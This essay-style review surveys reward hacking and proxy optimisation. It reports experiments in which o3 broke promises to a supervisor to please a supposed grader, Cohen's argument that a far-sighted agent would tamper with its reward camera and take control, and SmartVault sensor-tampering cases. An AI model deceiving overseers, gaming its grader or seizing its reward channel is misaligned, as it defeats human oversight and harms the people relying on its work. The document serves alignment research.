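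In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Both had read about honesty and about finishing tasks, so imitation alone would not explain a difference in their behavior.

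Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late model was already breaking its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9 percent in the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task done.

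Across 14 coding evaluations, the late models also followed the grader's supposed taste in programming style more than the early ones. The trend was flat or much weaker when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that was trained to exploit tests shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original.

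The tendency grew during a run meant to improve o3's abilities, so this is better evidence about ordinary training than the deliberately built model is. But the evidence comes from one run, and the growth varied between evaluations. The researchers also planted the beliefs, chose tasks that forced a conflict, and did not test the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through documents because telling a model what its grader likes can reveal that it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model faced with a conflict between users and the grader chose the users because, according to its written reasoning, graders would reward that choice.

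## The diamond in the vault: wanting the thing or wanting a high evaluation

The o3 experiments were designed to separate doing what people want from doing what a grader rewards. Several researchers have analysed the same difference using a simpler example, a diamond. People disagree about what health or happiness is, but a diamond is either in the room or it isn't. So if a system built to protect a diamond protects only the appearance of one, we can't blame the vagueness of human values.

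### Two reporters that fit the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge predicted videos, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video the reward model rates highest. The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, but the criterion is whether it appears to be there in the video.

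Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and still earn approval, as the robot hand in front of the object did. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

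They start from the premise that the predictor must somehow represent the swap internally, or it could not have predicted the video. They therefore consider training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal computation. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

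Suppose the predictor represents what is at every position in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad. A "direct translator" searches the positions for the diamond and reports which of these places it is in. A "human simulator" ignores the positions and predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The table shows what each would answer in some invented cases.

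| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A weak AI takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the camera | No | No | No |
| A strong AI swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last case separates the reporters, and people can't label it correctly. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss unless a labeller makes a mistake, in which case the human simulator's loss is lower because it copies the mistake. Yudkowsky's counting argument included a vast number of concepts that no learner would consider. The human simulator is a more serious alternative because it is the procedure that produced the labels.

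Better training data might separate the two. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software weaknesses in the camera. The operator uses number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

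People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world before they label examples. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can understand. A future protein model might predict how proteins fold long before anyone had enough computation to train one that explained why. The researchers want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, and within that limit the assistants might not learn as much as the predictor.

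Their most speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best for the same amount of computation. But that model might not have anything corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Translating what the predictor has already computed might be simpler than simulating a person, in which case the ordinary method would succeed.

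### The number on the box and the number in the camera

A reporter learns from labels that people prepared in advance. An agent that learns while it acts can also run experiments to find out where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this ability makes the problem worse. When people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

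Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In the vault example, the box could show 1 while the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise.

The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit perfectly as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by putting a card with a different number between the two. The reward will match the card, because the agent receives the camera's reading. From then on, the best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering, regardless of what happens to the diamond.

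The argument for a full takeover needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the box explanation as far more plausible than the camera explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
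5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, where winning is possible.

An invented example shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose guarding the diamond earns 0.9 per step under either explanation. Covering the camera with a card that reads 1 earns 1 per step if the camera explanation is right and nothing if the box explanation is right. The agent gives the camera explanation a 10 percent probability, and a test uses up one step. After the test, the agent expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 per step, compared with 0.9 if it never tests. The test is therefore worthwhile for an agent that plans more than 91 steps ahead, but not for one that plans five.

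Cohen accepts that such short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only plays chess is another, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a program that records the result. The chess agent would have no reason to test the more complicated hypothesis, and testing it through chess moves would be hard.

Cohen and Hutter also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible world-model predicts. In the example, the worst case for testing is that the box explanation is right and the agent wastes a step. The agent therefore keeps guarding the diamond, provided it is pessimistic enough to keep considering both explanations.

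The podcast's hosts suggest that developers could hold up false cards during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the agent could still believe its reward is "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". He adds that repeated corrections might make this explanation so complicated that the agent ignored it, and he would like people to investigate that. One host asks why an agent would take over the world when it could just edit its own memory. Cohen replies that people would then shut it down, so an agent that cares about distant rewards would also have to secure the computer.

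The card experiment establishes what predicts the reward, but the agent will pursue the camera's reading only if it aims to get reward, as Cohen and colleagues' idealised agent does by definition. Someone could try to build an agent with a different aim, or question whether training by reward produces an agent that aims to get reward.

### Pointing at the diamond itself

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in 2011. A reward maximiser predicts what number the box will output after each plan and picks the highest. Dewey's agent instead applies its current standard U directly to the future it predicts:

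value of a plan = the sum, over possible futures h, of P(h given the plan) × U(h)

Suppose the plan is to rewire the box so that it always outputs 1 and then let a thief take the diamond. The reward maximiser scores the plan 1 because it predicts a reward of 1. Dewey's agent judges the same future by its present standard and scores it 0 because the diamond is gone. In "Stable Pointers to Value", Abram Demski notes that the agent can also be uncertain about U and learn it, in which case it averages over several possible standards, weighted by their probability.

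*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies a similar idea to agents that use reward as evidence of a hidden value. It adds a constraint on the agent's actions, which removes the incentive to tamper with the reward. The constraint refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so designers don't have to list every action that counts as tampering.

Directly evaluating the future solves the problem of the rewired box, but U still has to evaluate the right thing. If U takes camera footage as its input, perfectly faked footage gets the highest score. So U has to apply to the agent's model of the world behind the footage, and designers then have to identify what represents the diamond in that model.

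In "The Pointers Problem" (2020), John Wentworth argues that it is hard to get a learner to value the things people value, because those things are latent variables in people's own models of the world, which people infer but never observe directly. The learner has to find what corresponds to these variables in its own model, which may divide up the world differently.

A diamond is a fairly easy case, since a model that records the position of every atom contains enough information to locate a lump of carbon with the right structure. But suppose the owner wants the diamond that belonged to her grandmother, as von Wright's man wanted his grandfather's knife. An exact copy would not do, and a model that records only present positions has no information about which diamond is the original. Some human concepts may not correspond to anything real. If a person wants a house free of ghosts, a correct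 model of the house can't represent that preference as the person meant it.

Christiano and colleagues had met much the same difficulty when they considered a predictor with no concept of a robber. Dewey's agent doesn't remove this difficulty, because an agent with a slightly wrong concept of a diamond would protect it as firmly as a correct one.

### Searching for diamonds and searching for mistakes

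Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some designs fail for a more basic reason than a slightly wrong concept of a diamond. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, a grader estimates how many diamonds each would produce, and the actor's only aim is a high estimate. Turner calls this grader-optimisation. The actor has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, because they serve its aim as well as plans that make diamonds.

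This can happen without any tampering. The grader might be a mathematical function that nobody could physically alter, or it might be defined as the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan after long thought. Although Einstein is dead, a plan could still contain an argument that would have misled him.

Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. "Value-child" cares about working hard, while "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike until evaluation-child finds that she rates his plans higher when they involve the gym teacher she has a crush on. Once he is much more intelligent, he finds a strange pattern of chalk marks that would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, intending it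 to resemble evaluation-child.

Part of the problem is a statistical effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest-rated of ten plans is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. An actor that understands the grader can produce a plan that is overrated by far more than chance would allow, because it can design the plan to exploit a known weakness.

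Turner does not think a more accurate grader would solve this. Two people who are fanatical about diamonds might disagree about whether pink or white ones are better, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He expects an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds to make no diamonds, no matter how closely its grader agrees with people about ordinary plans. He was about 95 percent confident that developers would fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

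Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a perfectly instilled value. Developers trying to make an AI care about diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of them. Or they might reward it for thoughts about "pretty, transparent rocks" and later find it filling the universe with quartz. That AI would pursue quartz as effectively as Turner's actor pursues high ratings. Shah also saw an advantage in graders, because a person who is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them decide.

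Turner answered that values need not be perfect. An agent with many separate tendencies to favour diamonds can lose one and still make diamonds, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. Shah agreed that losing a tendency could be harmless, but said the real danger was a tendency towards the wrong object. He also argued that a grader only needs to be robust enough that the actor can't exploit its errors.

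Shah then asked what an AI that values diamonds would do if it could make its factories slightly more efficient by allowing some impurities. It would have to decide whether the result still counted as diamond, and searching for efficiency would keep producing such cases. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's distinction, replied that this AI would have a reason to be careful. It might accept 99.9 percent purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again. An actor that wants high ratings has no reason to be careful in this way, because the grader's errors help it.

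Steven Byrnes objected that the contrast depends on whose concept of a diamond counts. An AI that values diamonds as it understands them may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make them, while its programmer sees an exploited loophole. The AI has no internal conflict, but only because the description leaves out the programmer. Byrnes also thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He said he objected to agents that mainly or only optimise a grader's output, not to agents that use a grader when they choose to.

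Wei Dai said that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also to persuade himself of something terrible. He therefore tries to limit his search and improve his judgement, and he asked whether someone who searches very widely eventually becomes a grader-optimiser. Turner thought not, so long as the person is looking for a good plan and the high rating is a by-product. This answers the question about motive, but Dai's practical worry remains, because someone who sincerely wants a good plan can still choose a disastrous one that looks good.

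Turner therefore seems right about how each system would respond to a known error in its standard. If they were told that a plan only appears to produce diamonds, an agent that values diamonds would drop the plan, while evaluation-child would care only whether the grader could find out. The distinction does not give developers a way to train the better agent, and Shah and Byrnes are right that the training signal still has to come from fallible people.

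### What a reward leaves behind

In "Reward is not the optimization target", also from 2022, Turner argues that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. He describes reward as something that changes the agent's habits of thought. If developers give a robot +1 each time it touches a diamond, the update strengthens whatever computation led it there. The robot may end up attracted to diamonds, or to shiny things, without ever representing the reward.

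Training a system with a grader does not by itself make it a grader-optimiser. Christiano and colleagues' backflipping robot learned from a reward model, but it presumably had no representation of that model. If that is typical, Cohen's argument fails for many trained systems because it starts by assuming that the agent is trying to get reward.

A host of Hear This Idea puts a version of this objection to Cohen, saying that a breeder who repeatedly picks the best-behaved dog from a litter can produce obedient dogs without any of them knowing about the selection. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a long series of unfamiliar video games. Each game has a different goal, so the agent can't rely on fixed habits and has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to do. The agent could interfere with that observation, whatever anyone calls it.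 Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to.

Cohen and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Cohen agrees that an agent trained on a narrow task such as chess might just want to win, and Turner claims that agents do not automatically want reward. They disagree about agents that must work out new goals as they go. The o3 experiments give Cohen some support, but the effect varied between evaluations, which would be surprising if reward were the model's only aim.

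### Experiments that separate the diamond from the sensors

In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues turned the SmartVault problem into a test that researchers could run. They built four text datasets, including a text version of the diamond vault. Each example came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred, and a language model could already predict these measurements accurately. Among the examples in which every measurement was positive, a detector had to separate real successes from tampering. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement. This suggests that researchers can recover some of what a network has learned beyond the measurements, at least on ready-made examples. Christiano and colleagues had set a much higher standard, asking for a method that would also work against plans humans can't understand.

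*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed. The two need different remedies. A better criterion doesn't stop an agent from taking over the channel that reports the score, so preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent neither controls its reward signal nor can gain control of it. The boundary is not sharp, since the paper lists the robot hand as ordinary reward hacking although it interfered with the camera's view.

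A natural precaution is to limit how much an agent can gain from its reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a satiation signal, which rewards an agent for relieving a need and has a provable upper limit on its total return. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, ended their episodes in both tasks with the need relieved and the task unsolved. When agents could relieve the need themselves, the signal was worse than no signal, but a modest penalty for doing so made them do the task again.

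Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, so the agents gave up reward by tampering, unlike the far-sighted planners in Cohen's argument, which tamper because it earns the most reward. The agents probably found tampering, the easier option, early in training and never learned that solving the task earned more, which fits Turner's account of reward as something that builds habits. An agent can therefore learn to pursue the measurement at the expense of the task even when that is a poor way to get reward.

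## Learned faces and learned values: do rich models leave anything important out?

Most of what people want from life has many parts, and a learned score might capture nearly all of them but miss one. In "Value is Fragile" (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that one omission could ruin the result. For example, a machine with every human value except boredom might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever.

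Some readers objected that any capable machine would need something like boredom, because a machine that always does the same thing never finds anything better. The post had already answered that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. Exploration is useful to them only while it turns up improvements, whereas people want variety partly for its own sake.

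### The nose in a child's drawing

Grace (2022) replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace looked at computer-generated portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist and found almost none with an obviously wrong shape, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

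Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept expecting such omissions after machines had begun to learn from examples instead. The medical rubrics fit her description well, since they listed dozens of criteria for an answer but left out relevance to the person asking.

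Grace also distinguishes leaving something out from getting it slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's example sets one component of value to zero, so we can infer little from it about a system that gets every component slightly wrong. More data should shrink such errors. People presumably learn many of their values from examples too, so differences between people may arise in much the same way. If a machine's values differed from yours by no more than your neighbour's do, the future it chose might be about as good for you as one your neighbour chose. Grace could not think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers trained it to have, since its real goals could be almost anything.

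### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), was unimpressed by the portraits. He asked to be woken when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that a program may have learned what faces look like, but the image it would rate as the most face-like possible doesn't look much like a human face.

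In the online exchange that followed, people first disagreed about what "most face-like" means. The portraits came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images and another, the discriminator, scores how much each image resembles a real photograph. One defender of the analogy pointed out that setting all the generator's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal face.

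A critic answered that the most probable output is the wrong thing to look at, because someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality. The most probable essay from a language model might be a single word. Finding the best essay requires a measure of quality that stays accurate at the top of its range, which a generator of typical faces doesn't need.

In a GAN, the generator learns to raise the discriminator's score while the discriminator keeps learning to tell the generator's latest images from photographs. Another participant predicted that the faces would turn strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. Nobody in the exchange tested this. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari policies had failed in a similar way when trained against frozen reward models.

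The defenders' better example was the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a typical image remains. Developers can steer it with a classifier, a network that scores how likely an image is to belong to some category. Roughly, the probability of producing image x becomes proportional to

p(x) × c(x)^w

where p(x) is the image's ordinary probability, c(x) is the classifier's score for "face", and w is the strength of the steering. This has the same form as the KL-penalty formula in Gans's example, with ln c(x) as the reward and w as 1/λ.

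Suppose ordinary faces make up one in a thousand of the unsteered images and score 0.99, while certain meaningless patterns make up one in a trillion and score 0.999999. When w is 1, faces outnumber the patterns by about a billion to one. The patterns become more common than faces only when w is above about 2,060. A user who wants a face has no reason to steer nearly that hard, so the classifier's mistake does no harm.

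The critic accepted that staying close to typical images prevents nightmarish results, but thought this worked mainly because faces are typical images. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce strange faces if a classifier steered it towards them. Good plans for the future may pose the same problem, because a cure for a disease or a new kind of city would be unlike anything in the training data. A defender of the analogy noted that when diffusion models generate plans instead of pictures, stronger steering already produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

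Both sides were right about the use they had in mind. A learned model can leave out very little and work well when people want more examples of something that already exists. But if they want something better than any example, they have to rely on the model's scores for things unlike the examples.

### How small is a small error?

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agreed with Grace about one kind of small error. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned score. If the two never differ by more than ε, then the outcome with the highest learned score has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best outcome, because U′ can overrate the chosen outcome and underrate the best one by at most ε each.

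They expect learned scores to be wrong in another way, slightly off in nearly all situations and enormously off in a few. Their example is the SmartVault, where the score is accurate until a plan fools the sensors. Suppose a machine can choose among 10,000 plans whose true values lie between 0 and 1, except for one that hacks the sensors and is worth −100. The learned score is within 0.01 of the truth for the other 9,999 plans but gives the hack 1.5. The average error is at most about 0.02, yet a machine that picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose the hack, which a random choice would select one time in 10,000.

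So even if more data shrinks the average error, as Grace claims, that may give no protection. Jenner and Treutlein also note that the faces only show that a program can reproduce what is in its training data. There are no examples of better-than-human results to reproduce. The obvious alternative is to optimise against a discriminator, but they say the image it scores highest is not a face.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that learned models do leave out something important, at least for ordinary networks. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a classifier would score highly. They found visual static and abstract patterns that it labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence.

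Classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs do much better. During this training, a program slightly alters each image to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network has to learn to label the altered image correctly. When Shibani Santurkar and colleagues adjusted images in 2019 to raise such a classifier's score for a category, recognisable objects appeared. This partly meets Soares's challenge, but they limited how far each image could move from its starting point, so they were not looking for the highest-scoring image of all.

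Resistance training also needs correct labels for the altered images. Labelling is easy for pictures, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change, but it is much harder for plans. One participant in the exchange observed that people are nearly perfect at recognising faces but not at recognising good futures. If labellers mistake a bad plan for a good one, training on more plans like it teaches the network to rate them highly.

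### GPT-4 and the burning building

In 2023 Matthew Barnett moved the argument from faces to language models. He asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Yudkowsky had once imagined someone wishing for their mother to get away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie granting the wish by hurling her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Unlike the genie and the broom, GPT-4 generally did what people meant.

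Barnett argued that MIRI had thought it would be difficult to obtain an explicit function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would. He did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people, since a machine could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, at least for outcomes described in words, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. He thought ordinary human judgement was a fair standard because Yudkowsky's essay about the wish had placed all the relevant judgements in the wisher's own brain. He agreed that making a machine care about this function was a separate, unsolved problem.

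Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He had stressed the complexity of human values because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one, and a machine can predict people's judgements without making them its goal. Soares had long held that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful machine to pursue *any* chosen goal.

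Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, cited a paper in which Soares had already said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might not act on them. People understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. Bensinger also asked what GPT-4 had added, since a machine could always have asked a person. Barnett thought it considerably more useful to have the function in a computer, which seems right for training, where a reward model may have to score millions of outputs.

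Both sides can quote MIRI's earlier writing. In "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data could fully mark out a category like "good". Barnett described a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was concerned with what people could convey while a machine was still weak enough to correct, and that a good understanding of "good" might come too late. One of his colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected machines to handle language so well so early. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, which may partly explain why this dispute was so hard to settle.

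### Stating a standard, applying it under pressure, and acting on it

Barnett's evidence mostly shows that a model can state what people value. His function would be safe to maximise only if its judgements also stayed accurate on outputs that a policy had optimised to score highly. Separately, a model can fail to act on the values it can state, even if it is a chatbot that nobody uses as a judge.

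Language models have become good at the first of these. The main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* nearly matched the average physician at judging medical answers, although the study's judges disagreed sharply about science.

Their judgements hold up less well under optimisation. In the same study, a judge related to the one used in training was more lenient than the main judge, and the gap widened after training because the policy had moved towards answers that this kind of judge overrates, while the judges themselves stayed the same. A test on ordinary answers would have missed most of the increase, much as testing a face model on typical portraits doesn't show what its highest-scoring image will look like.

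It is harder to find out whether a model acts on the values it can state. In the 2023 discussion, one participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Another was willing to say that language models already care about people's preferences, but doubted that they do so robustly. Robust caring would have to extend correctly to new situations, outweigh any other aims, and survive much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, build models that users could not talk into ignoring their rules.

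Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 are more informative here than GPT-4's good answers. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. It could presumably have explained in either case why people should keep promises, so being able to state the value was not enough to make it act on it. That version had no safety training, and models with such training may do better.

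### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic about what language models learn. He defines values as systematic preferences and argues that nobody could write them all down, because most influence people's decisions unnoticed. Even a shopper with a list of 24 criteria would not know how to score a product's elegance, how much weight to give it against safety, or whether to simply add up the scores. A model trained on billions of human texts absorbs many of these judgements.

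Heylighen's account of evolution suggests why a rich criterion might resist exploitation better than a simple one. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste as a proxy for poison, which can fail because some poisonous fruit is sweet. But natural selection removed animals that made such mistakes systematically, and over time it added many other checks, from pain and immune responses to memory and social norms. Heylighen stresses that these checks never combine into a single number. They are partly independent, so a fruit that gets past one may still fail another. A reward model, however, does combine everything into a single number, so a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another.

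Evolution also kept testing its proxies against what they stood for, because animals that ate poison died. A network trained on text learns from what people have written about good and bad, which is the criterion, with much weaker correction from what later happened to those people. People's writing also contains more than one set of values. Christian and colleagues found that the Llama and Gemma language models already differed over "freedom" and "love" before any preference training, so the values a model absorbs depend partly on how its developers trained it.

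Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because they do not have to keep themselves alive. He concludes that people need not fear that models will want to dominate anyone. He expects sycophancy instead, because developers select models for pleasing users, and he points to people whose delusions worsened because a chatbot encouraged them. His expectation of sycophancy agrees with the evidence on approval, but his conclusion about domination does not follow. Models without an evolved drive lack one source of harmful goals, but training can be another, and o3's reward-seeking grew during training even though o3 had no need to survive.

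He also rejects the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He argues that an intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would have far too many possibilities to consider, and that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function, a complete numerical score for outcomes. That may rule out a perfect maximiser, but exploiting a flawed score requires much less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers was enough.

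### Is there one set of true values to miss?

All these arguments compare a learned score with what people *really* value. Steiner, in *Goodhart*, doubts that there is always a single answer to what someone really values. People are physical systems, and even a complete description of someone's brain could fit several good models of what that person wants. If so, a machine that learns values has no single correct model to aim for, and its designers should find a way to do without one.

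Suppose a woman phones her mother every evening. In one model of her, she wants her mother to be happy; in another, she enjoys the conversation; and in a third, she wants to keep a promise to call. On ordinary evenings, calling fits all three models. Then someone offers her software that imitates her so well that her mother will never notice. Accepting fits only the first model. She may never have had a preference that settles whether to accept, and more data about her past calls would not reveal one.

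Steiner calls the usual picture, in which true values are a tiny target and optimisation drives a machine away from it, "Absolute Goodhart". In his alternative, "Relative Goodhart", people can only compare one inferred set of values with other inferred sets. The theoretical arguments still apply, but they show how reasonable models of the same person diverge under optimisation. Steiner still thinks a machine behaves badly if it models people in a way they would object to, settles disagreements between the models in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. These tests rely on people's preferences about how machines should interpret them, so they are circular, which Steiner accepts.

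This partly supports Grace, who also thinks of human values as a region with room for many people. It is less reassuring about optimisation, because the models agree mainly in familiar situations. Steiner advises keeping machines away from situations where the models diverge. One reader replied that this may be impossible if people want machines to invent new technologies, since every option may then be unfamiliar.

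His objection applies better to the phone calls than to most of the failures researchers have recorded. The graders wanted the robot to hold the object, but it only put its hand in front of the object. The shopper wanted an 8K television and got something else. No reasonable model of these people would count either result as a success. Jenner and Treutlein make a similar point about the hacked sensors, which they think people with quite different values would all dislike if they knew what was happening.

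## Simple measures and learned criteria under optimisation: the formal results

The percentage of red skin on an apple measures one feature, while a reward model's score can depend on thousands of features of an answer. These extra dimensions don't necessarily make the score safer to maximise, though people sometimes expect them to. "Dimension" can mean how many valued features the score leaves out, how complicated a line it can draw between good and bad outputs, or how many different outputs an optimiser can search. A learned criterion usually leaves out less than a simple measure does, but it also draws more complicated lines across a much larger space, which creates other problems.

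### Valued features that the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of features that people want more of. Every feature uses limited resources and has a minimum value. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and raise its score further.

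Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below 0. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the site started with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, it had a total of 16, so optimising the proxy makes it worse.

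In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth reduces the problem to two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone drives y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

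If the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, the final state is a loss. A robot that leaves y alone for as long as possible first raises x to 3.58, which increases the total to 6.58. It then gives up all 3 units of y to gain another 0.66 of x, which reduces the total to 4.24. If the world starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, the same final state is a slight improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. Their condition concerns the set of states that stay within the resource limit and have at least a chosen level of true value, ignoring the features' minimums. This set must be compact for every such level, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction always leads out of it, because the state either exceeds the resource limit or falls below the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds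 exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth objects that the proviso may not hold. The two-feature example satisfies compactness, yet maximising x from (2, 2) does no lasting harm, because y cannot fall below 0. Compactness also excludes every case where true value has a lower limit. If true value cannot fall below −10, every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so it is not compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks states identically but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximising x still ruins a good starting state, although compactness no longer holds.

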